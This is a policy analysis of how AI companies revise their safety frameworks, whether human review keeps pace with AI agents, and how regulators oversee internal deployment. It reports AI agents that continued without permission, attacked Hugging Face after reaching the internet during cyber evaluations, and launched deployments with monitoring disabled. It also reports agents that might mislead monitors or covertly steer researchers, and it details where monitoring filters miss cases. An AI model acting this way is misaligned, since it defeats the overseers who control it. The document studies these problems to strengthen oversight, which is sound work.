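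Under this procedure, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The year before, GPT‑4o had reportedly exceeded an internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It would rely instead on its usage policies and on investigating misuse. This reasoning may well be right, and OpenAI published it along with the change. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the new document as not much of a commitment but still considered its structure more sensible than the old one's.

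Thirteen months later, harmful manipulation reappeared in the Frontier Governance Framework, presumably because of the European code. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and does not yet estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. A legal requirement can keep a risk in the document, but the company still has a lot of freedom in how it handles that risk.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

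The most disputed change so far is the one Anthropic made to its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. In the original policy, Anthropic promised to have matching safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, and to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that Anthropic used to describe the policy as a public promise not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

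Version 3.0 no longer contains that language. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as a firm commitment, but protecting model weights from theft by governments became a recommendation. In place of the pledge, Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. One goal is to find a way of attacking its own systems that works better than the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find flaws through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic will report its progress, but the goals are not binding.

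Anthropic also replaced a threshold with one that is much harder to reach. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one. That same month, Anthropic had said it was becoming difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

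Anthropic gave several reasons for the new policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as models reached the thresholds, and they had mostly not done so. A single company might also be unable to provide the safeguards intended for later levels. RAND, an American research organisation, had concluded that stopping the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

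These reasons rest on the argument that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the security those thresholds required ready by then without a pause that might last for years. He thought a company that paused alone would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He also argued that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessments, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have had such serious consequences.

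Karnofsky did credit the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on making models harder to trick, work that would otherwise have competed with their other priorities. He concluded that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

Critics replied that if Anthropic could rewrite the pledge whenever its leaders thought a pause unwise, it would only ever have paused if its leaders wanted to. Some said that employees had told them the policy was binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a first attempt to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy had an escape clause, but also that Anthropic failed to correct the widespread impression that its pledge was firm.

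Their first reaction was negative, but they became more favourable as they studied the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public pledge would have caused an outcry and they doubted that a Risk Report admitting to high risk would. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some might now weaken theirs without publishing anything comparable in return.

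Honesty is a good reason to withdraw a false promise, but giving that reason also concedes the critics' main point, that the pledge would not have held once it became expensive. Anthropic presents changing the policy before reaching the higher levels as a virtue. This was more candid than waiting, and it also meant that the company never had to choose in public between pausing and breaking its word.

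### Weaker safeguards when a rival has none

Both companies have also written exceptions into their rules that let them lower their safeguards without an amendment. These exceptions rest on the marginal-risk argument that rivals' models pose much of the danger anyway.

Anthropic's exception grew over time. Williams and Freund report that the first version of the policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed them if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also have pressed the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 starts from weaker safeguards than the earlier versions had planned, and Anthropic will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

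This change matters most when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, which is most of the time. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to keep the stronger safeguards if it was unsure. Now it promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards only if it has strong evidence of them and the cost is similar, so it can keep the weaker ones when it is unsure.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its own requirements for a capability if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

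These conditions are reasonable, but the same document allows a similar result in a less visible way. Whenever the SAG decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The requirement to tell the public does not apply to this step. A reviewer could therefore accept a somewhat weaker safeguard because a rival's model is already available, without invoking the exception.

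The harm from such exceptions is also easy to underestimate when several companies use them. Suppose five companies each block 99 per cent of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a sixth blocks 80 per cent. If the filters fail independently, someone who tries each company's model once has about a 24 per cent chance of getting help. If one of the five relaxes its filter to 81 per cent, still slightly better than the sixth company's, the chance rises to about 38 per cent. If all five do the same, it rises to about 72 per cent. The first company to relax adds about 14 percentage points and the last only about six, so each company can argue more convincingly than the one before that its own change adds little risk.

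Common standards would reduce the need for exceptions. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI proposed some in December 2026, partly so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage. OpenAI suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and that outsiders cannot verify those OpenAI has published. Rigorously confirming how dangerous a rival's model is would be at least as hard.

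### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

The changes to the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI announced in August 2026 raise the opposite problem, a company that changes its practice faster than its rules. Journalists called the changes a "rewrite", while OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework and that it needed a broader approach because of what it was seeing in its upcoming models. The new version is supposed to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and OpenAI intends to involve outside organisations. Axios reports that the company denied it was simply reacting to the Hugging Face attack.

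OpenAI rated Astra Critical two weeks after announcing the rewrite of its framework, and released it under the old version. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT‑6 Cyber, a model for security specialists that had helped find 588 unknown flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. GPT‑6.2 Astra followed 12 days later. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement framework before any of these releases.

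In the meantime, OpenAI has described its stricter requirements in blog posts. Several, such as monitoring every training run in which its more capable models use tools, go well beyond the 2025 text. Waiting for a new document before introducing them would have made little sense, but a requirement that exists only in a blog post has no amendment procedure. If OpenAI found the monitoring too expensive next year, it could scale it back without a recommendation from the SAG, and outsiders might not find out.

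### Telling a correction from a retreat

There is a good case for letting companies revise these frameworks. Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, when language models were essentially chat programs, and OpenAI's 2025 framework did not track the long-range autonomy that mattered so much in the Hugging Face attack. A company that could not change its rules would still be checking for the wrong dangers. Revisions can also add restrictions, as when Anthropic's April 2026 amendment gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in who reviews Risk Reports.

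The case against letting companies change their own approval rules is that a rule constrains a company only when the company would rather do something else. If the company revises each rule as such a conflict approaches, the rules describe what it was going to do anyway. It can give a sensible explanation for every revision and may even be sincere, because people who are about to lose to a competitor find arguments against stopping unusually persuasive.

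The timing of a change is some evidence of which description fits. Anthropic dropped its lower threshold for automated research just as its models were approaching it, which counts against the company. However, flaws in a threshold are also easiest to see when a model gets near it, so timing alone can't settle the question.

Published reasons help more if they are specific enough to be shown wrong. Anthropic gave unusually full reasons, and some can be checked. For instance, if the main obstacle to a pause is that competitors would carry on, Anthropic should become more willing to pause if they agree to stop too. It is much harder to hold a company to a statement that a framework no longer fits current models.

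Advance notice would let employees and outsiders object while the old rule still applied. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day of its release, and OpenAI's 30-day rule lets the company give notice after a change. Requiring consent from someone who does not benefit from the release would be a stronger check than notice. Anthropic already requires approval from its board and the Trust for a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, and it could require the same for any change that weakens a safeguard. OpenAI could give the SSC an explicit veto over amendments to either of its frameworks.

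Companies could reasonably object that notice and consent would slow down urgent improvements. They should therefore be allowed to tighten a rule at once and have to wait only when they loosen one. A company could also apply the looser rule only to models it has not yet begun to test, so that nobody could change a threshold to let a particular model through. However, large revisions usually tighten some rules and loosen others. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause and added reports on internal models, and Anthropic considers the result an improvement. Someone would have to identify which parts of such a revision loosen the rules and delay only those, and that person should probably not report to the executive who proposed the revision.

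## Whether human approval keeps up with AI agents

An approval rule that nobody can quietly rewrite still depends on approvers having time to examine what they approve and some evidence that does not come from the system they are judging. AI agents make both harder to get because they produce far more work than people can read and now write many of the tests, summaries and explanations that approvers rely on.

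In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) separate three jobs a company can give to agents: doing AI research, reviewing it, and authorising what happens next. They call the gradual transfer of all three "handoff". It would be complete when agents built their own successors and no person directed, carried out, reviewed or authorised any part of the process. The authors work for Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Apollo also offers a tool that checks what coding agents are about to do, according to Inc. Russia, so it stands to gain if companies and governments worry more about review. But the paper's main figures come from the AI companies.

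### How much the companies have handed over

Agents already do most of the work by volume. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it said that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, also gives a figure of over 90 per cent, but for the share of AI research and development in which Claude at least does large parts of a task under close direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work.

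These figures measure quantity better than importance, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge. An agent may write 50 lines where an engineer would have written ten, and the few lines an engineer still writes may be the important ones. Outsiders also have little evidence to check the figures against. According to *When AI Builds AI*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

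Companies have handed over much of the review as well. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that software screened every action before an agent carried it out. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and the software blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. People could not have done this job, because even at one second per decision it would have occupied more than 1,700 of them full-time for the month.

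After agents have acted, a separate monitoring system reads transcripts, the records of what they did. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Other software sorts through those, and about 50 reach a person.

Authorisation is the job that companies have handed over least to AI agents. People still set the overall direction of research, and chief executives, chief scientists, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and safety committees still decide whether training and release go ahead. Pistillo and colleagues expect this to change, because each human step holds up work more as everything around it speeds up. Anthropic found that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person to respond. Without that wait, a session could finish in about a fifth of the time, which gives a company racing its competitors a reason to remove the person.

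### What it would take to read the flags

If a reviewer needs ten minutes to read a flagged transcript and decide whether anything is wrong, reading all 100,000 would take about 16,700 hours a week, or about 417 people working 40 hours each. One reviewer could read 50 in a little over eight hours, about one working day.

Anthropic has not published the total number of transcripts, but it says the system flags one or two per thousand. From this, Pistillo and colleagues infer a weekly total of 50 million to 100 million. The table applies the same ten minutes to each group.

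| What people would read each week | Transcripts | Hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that now reach a person | 50 | About 8 | Less than one |
| Everything the monitor flags | 100,000 | About 16,700 | About 417 |
| Every transcript | 50–100 million | About 8–17 million | About 208,000–417,000 |

A ten-minute review is probably too short for an agent that worked all night and longer than necessary for one that fixed a typing error. At half an hour each, the flags alone would need 1,250 reviewers. Few people can tell sabotage from clumsy programming in a research codebase, and most of those who can would prefer to do research. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, the people who read Anthropic's 50 cases specialise in AI control, the study of how to use a model safely without assuming it is well behaved.

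A single project can produce more text than anyone could read. In 88 hours, about 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem generated 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all.

The figures show that almost nobody reads transcripts to look for misbehaviour, but the 50 cases represent only dedicated safety review. Engineers also see some of the agents' work when they supervise a task or check a code change, so people do see part of the 99.9999 per cent that safety review does not cover. A flag means only that software has marked something for a closer look, and most flags are presumably false alarms.

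Pistillo and colleagues also worry about a surge in flagged transcripts. If an incident produced 5,000 serious flags and reviewers kept reading 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. A company in an emergency would surely assign more people, and 21 reviewers could read 5,000 transcripts in a week at ten minutes each. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript. That is soon enough to detect a pattern of bad behavior, but an agent can do a lot in a week, and the review would come too late to interrupt an attack.

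### What the filters save, and what they may miss

Filtering saves more than 400 people's work each week, and without it Anthropic would have to read a small sample or run far fewer agents. Software can also find things that a tired person would overlook, because it checks the last transcript of the week as thoroughly as the first. It can compare thousands of sessions to find a pattern that is invisible in any one of them. Inc. Russia reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, said nobody could have made sense of the records without AI.

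Filtering cases before human review is worthwhile only if the important ones get through every stage. Suppose a monitor flags 90 per cent of sabotage attempts, later filters keep 80 per cent of those, and a human reviewer recognises 90 per cent of what arrives. The whole process then catches about 65 per cent of attempts, even though no stage looks especially weak. A company that published only the first figure would make the process look far more effective than it is.

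Published evidence on these monitoring systems seems to cover automated flagging better than human review. OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with invented transcripts containing the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. But GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic reports how often a monitor flags these transcripts, not how often they get through the later filters to a person. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that it had not extensively evaluated how well AI summarises transcripts or how well people review them. OpenAI lists standards for the reliability of its human reviewers as future work.

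Miss rates are hard to interpret, as one of Anthropic's filters for customers' conversations shows. Claude assesses each conversation just after replying. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that this check finds 78 per cent of the potentially harmful conversations that a more resource-intensive classifier flags, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. It therefore misses about one in five of the conversations the classifier flags, but the comparison doesn't show how many both miss. The figures also come from chats with users, and an agent working inside the company may be much harder to judge.

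A company could estimate how many real problems its filters discard by having people read a random sample of the rejected flags. If one rejected flag in 100 was a real problem, a reviewer who read about 300, which would take 50 hours, would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the rate was one in 1,000, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 for the same chance, which would take 500 hours, or a week for 12 or 13 people. A company that runs 30,000 agents could afford this. The sample would measure how good the filters are but would rarely catch a single disastrous transcript, because a sample of 3,000 has only a 3 per cent chance of including any particular transcript out of 100,000.

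Filters also miss anything in work they do not cover. The monitors at both companies cover most but not all internal use. One lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, involved unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar failure with a different safeguard. A list of where each filter was running might have revealed these failures, which had little to do with how sophisticated the filters were.

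### AI systems as reviewers

Software that filters most of the work is already a reviewer, and companies have begun to use it openly as one. By June 2026, human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The company now has Claude review code that Claude has written. GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development* says that, according to an internal analysis, this review could have stopped about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chat website before they reached users. That is a useful gain from a check that costs little and never has a backlog. But about two-thirds of the bugs would still have got through, and most of those were presumably honest mistakes that nobody had tried to hide.

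One argument for AI reviewers is that there may be no alternative. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* sets out the argument that people cannot supervise systems much more capable than themselves, so AI will have to do a growing share of safety research. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, hopes to start with the easier problem of building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they would trust more than themselves to do it. Someone would still have to decide that the model deserved this trust, and they would need evidence for that decision.

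An AI reviewer may miss the same kinds of flaws as the model that wrote the code, especially if one model does both jobs. An agent might also realise that another model is watching and try to mislead it. Simon Willison, the blogger who examined Grok's prompts, has warned of this risk and says that models have already shown elements of such behaviour, Inc. Russia reports. He would rather rely on detailed records of network activity and conventional tools for analysing them. The agent does not write these records, but a person or software must still notice any suspicious entries.

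A human may approve an AI agent's code before the best evidence about it is available. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk. They applied methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a typical AI developer, which they pieced together from what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made public. OpenAI's monitor delivered its assessment about 30 minutes after an agent finished, by which time a colleague might already have approved the code. A new model makes this worse because it starts work at once, while the monitor still applies rules written for the old one.

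### People who approve without looking

Handing the final decision back to a person helps only if that person thinks about it. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, normally asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93 per cent of these requests. It had built an "auto mode", in which a classifier decides on most actions, partly because people stop reading a question they see all day.

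Users who accepted 93 per cent of requests were not necessarily careless. If 95 per cent of the requests are sensible, a perfectly attentive user would approve slightly more than these users did. To judge how carefully people review requests, we would need to know how many of the bad ones they approve, which can't be worked out from the acceptance rate alone. The classifier has been easier to measure. Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17 per cent of a small set of real cases in which an agent had done more than its user wanted. That is worse than a careful person would do, but possibly better than someone approving their 200th request of the day.

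Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, found that new users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, while long-standing users did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), an informal blog post on the study, reports that people supervised 73 per cent of actions in some way and that 0.8 per cent were irreversible. Anthropic concluded that requiring approval for every action would cause friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", as quoted in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*. Anthropic sells agents and so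 has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but older research supports it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that was usually right about when something needed attention. When it failed to alert them to an event, they noticed it 59 per cent of the time, while students with no computer noticed the same events 97 per cent of the time.

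Expertise reduces people's tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions but does not remove it. In a study published in *Radiology* in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system and that they could ignore. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the rating was correct, but 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced were right only 20 per cent of the time when the rating was wrong.

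Bad cases are also harder to spot when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. An approver who has seen 500 good requests in a row is in much the same position.

Research decisions are probably no safer. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), in which AI agents advised people on judgement calls in research. The experimenters had secretly assigned each agent an option to favour, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Pistillo and colleagues do not say how often people would have chosen it without the agent's advice, so the figure does not measure how many minds the agents changed. It does suggest that people would seldom put up much resistance to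 an agent with a hidden preference.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

A company can also decide that most approvals do not need a person. In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents describing Meta's plan to automate up to 90 per cent of its product risk reviews. These reviews examine whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. Previously, a team generally could not launch a feature until human reviewers had approved it. Under the plan, the team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, which would list the risks and what the team had to do about them before launch.

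Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones. But according to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Former employees worried that product managers, whom the company judges on how quickly they launch, would now be assessing their own risks.

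Meta's plan has some merit. The company changes its products constantly, and specialists who review the colour of a button have less time to review an agent that can read private messages. But the system identifies low-risk features from a form that the product team completes, and the team won't report a danger it hasn't noticed. The instant decision then gives the team a reason to stop looking, whereas the old reviewers might have questioned it further. Meta said that it audited the automated decisions, which is the right safeguard if the auditors examine the product as well as the form.

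It is unclear how much of this system was in place when Muse went through its product review in 2026.

### Whether people can keep the decisions that matter

Human approval can still work despite these problems if there are few important decisions. A company might train or release a new frontier model several times a year. Its senior managers cannot read 100,000 transcripts, but they can spend a week on each of those decisions, question the people who ran the tests and ask for more evidence. On this view, the number of agents makes little difference, just as a hospital director can decide whether to open a new surgical unit without watching every operation.

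Companies could strengthen human approval by listing the decisions they will never give to an agent. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the list include large training runs, internal and external deployment, and any weakening of the agents' supervision. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it was considering a requirement for human "review and approval of certain decisions" but had not said which ones.

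The objection is that managers base decisions on what they are told, and AI now prepares much of that information. Agents generate data and environments for testing models, and they summarise, filter and analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that its teams might "rely on model assistance for tasks that affect evaluation integrity". In code review, an agent submits its own explanation along with the work. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers argue that even a sharp reviewer tends to accept the agent's account of what it intended. Over months, reviewers also come to judge what is normal by the agents' code and tests, so a consistent blind spot can end up in the tests that should have exposed it.

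In a 1997 paper, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information, because a busy superior usually does best to approve what a better-informed subordinate recommends. A chief executive could therefore approve every release but have very little influence over what the company releases.

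Calling the decisions few is also questionable. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run, which training environments to exclude and which incidents to treat as minor. If agents make most of those, the managers who decide on the release may find that only one answer looks reasonable.

The objection is convincing about the evidence, but people can still keep control of the decision. They can spend their limited time checking a little of the raw material themselves instead of reading more summaries. A manager might ask a colleague to repeat one important test by hand, or to read 20 complete transcripts chosen at random. These checks would not catch everything, but an agent that slanted its summaries would run a real risk of being caught.

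A company can also test its approvers. Pistillo and colleagues propose mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and counting how many the approvers reject. American airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose results the test organisers already know. The scores would probably overstate how well approvers usually perform, because people are more careful when they suspect a test, but they would still be far more informative than an acceptance rate. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies also publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. If building time falls from six months to six weeks while checking still takes a month, the checkers will soon come under pressure to skip some checks.

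### Rules that an agent cannot ignore

Better approvers cannot stop an agent that exceeds its authority without submitting a request. GPT‑6.1 Astra sometimes continued without asking permission, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face submitted no request that an approver could have refused. Because a model has no job or bonus to lose, a procedure reliably constrains it only if the model lacks the access needed to bypass that procedure.

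Restricting what an agent can do is ordinary computer security. According to Inc. Russia, Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, thinks companies should apply to agents the same principles they use to control people's network access. An agent that only needs to read files should not be able to change them, and one that doesn't need the internet should have no connection to it. The software that refuses to run unreviewed code applies the same idea, since it works even if people forget the rule.

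Limiting an agent's access also reduces the number of approvals it needs, which makes people more likely to read each request. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that confining Claude Code to a sandbox cut permission requests by 84 per cent in its internal use, because the tool no longer needed approval for actions that could do no damage outside the sandbox.

People disagree about how far this approach can go. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling more capable agents will need further research. It also argues that companies need organisational standards to make sure staff use existing methods. Agents must be unable to control the monitoring too, and Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

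Access limits make agents safer but also less useful, so staff grant exceptions. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that these exceptions accumulate through decisions that each seem sensible. They also found a named role at one developer that could approve temporary use of a model before an audit had finished, but no publicly named role for withdrawing it. A company could make every exception expire after a fixed period unless someone renewed it, so that forgotten exceptions would not stay in force.

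According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, and some high-risk training environments will stay paused until people have reviewed them. Work in those environments is stopped by default, and reviewers decide what an agent will be able to do before it starts. This requires far fewer decisions than approving each action, and an agent cannot avoid review by failing to request approval.

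## Outside checks on internal approval

Outsiders can learn a good deal about an AI company's approval procedures, but much less about how it approved any particular model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their frameworks, so anyone can find out who signs off a release. Usually only the company knows whether a reviewer objected and whether the person who made the decision had an answer to the objection. An outsider who disagrees with an approval can criticise it in public. A regulator can demand information, seek a fine or go to court, but mostly after the company has acted.

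### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union now have rules on how developers manage the risks of frontier models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how well these rules, as of January 2026, cover models that a company uses internally.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company handles catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". This comes close to requiring approval before internal deployment. But the law does not define "extensively", specify who must decide, or set a test result that would rule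 out internal use, so a company could comply by writing a lenient procedure and following it.

Every three months, the company must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same rules as California's law on frameworks and internal use, but companies must report incidents sooner. Large developers must also register with the state every two years, which California doesn't require, so New York will at least know which companies it regulates. The New York law lacks California's protection for whistleblowers, and it covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

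The EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to assessing serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Kwon and Casper think the Act probably covers most internal deployment, because it applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use. But a company owes detailed reports on a model only when it places the model on the market. If the model stays inside the company, officials mainly receive the company's safety framework, which describes procedures in general terms.

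| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company write a framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs the code |
| Must it follow the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs the code |
| Does it need a regular outside audit? | No | No | No, though some models need outside testing |
| Must an official approve a model first? | No | No | No |
| What do officials learn about internal use? | A confidential summary every three months | A confidential summary every three months | Mainly the framework and reports of serious incidents |
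| How soon must it report a serious incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to withdraw a model from the market, but that power is little help against a model that never reached the market.

Illinois' SB 315 goes further than the other state laws by requiring annual audits from 2028. Officials in California and New York have no independent way to check the summaries they receive. An auditor under the Illinois law could compare a company's promises with its records and might notice, for example, that employees had started using a model before its safety review was complete. However, an annual audit may find a skipped approval only months later, and its value for internal deployment will depend on which records the auditors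 can see.

### What the laws would have missed

These rules would probably have done little to prevent the Hugging Face attack. The agents were taking part in a test, and OpenAI could have argued that testing a prototype was not extensive internal use. A quarterly summary might have mentioned the cyber evaluations but not that the monitors weren't running on them, because the state laws require only summaries, not the underlying evidence. Incident-reporting deadlines would not have helped either, since OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible.

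Kwon and Casper also point out that companies decide for themselves when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment, so a company can make a series of small changes without triggering one under the laws or its own framework. The problem is worse for systems used inside a company, where engineers may train them further every day and there are no customers to notice the difference and complain.

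A regulator also can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists. A bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not deploy its model, but the bill counts a model as deployed only once it leaves the developer's custody. A company that kept its model to itself could therefore break the rules for years without facing the ban.

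### Government review and lawsuits

In June and July 2026 the US government reviewed OpenAI's GPT‑5.6, adding an outside approval to the company's own. OpenAI's chief executive normally decides on a release, so an approver outside the company fills an obvious gap. How much that approver adds depends on the evidence it uses. Officials who read the same reports as OpenAI's reviewers would miss whatever those reports left out. They may find something new if they test the model themselves, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Astra.

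A government review of one release also has a narrow scope. While officials were considering GPT‑5.6, agents in OpenAI's cyber evaluations had already reached the internet. The model mainly responsible was a prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so officials reviewing GPT‑5.6 had little reason to ask about it.

A state that objects to how a company works can sue it under general laws, as California has done over the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit relies on laws against public nuisances and against unfair or fraudulent business practices. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, and the Associated Press reports that he calls its safety promises deceptive. If courts accept this argument, companies will have a stronger reason to keep their published promises, but also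 a reason to promise less.

The case also suggests how hard it is to get information from an unwilling company. Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, later that month. According to the complaint, quoted in the Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office and has published detailed reports on the attack. If a state official with subpoena powers has trouble getting answers, as the complaint claims, a journalist or researcher is unlikely to do better.

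### The assessors inside OpenAI

Some outsiders now work inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that study AI safety.

Outside testers previously worked mainly on the models themselves. For o3 in 2025, OpenAI gave METR, Apollo Research and others early versions and the final launch candidates, according to its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). The new assessors can also see parts of how OpenAI trains and monitors its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may receive source code, training data and technical documentation, depending on what each assessment needs.

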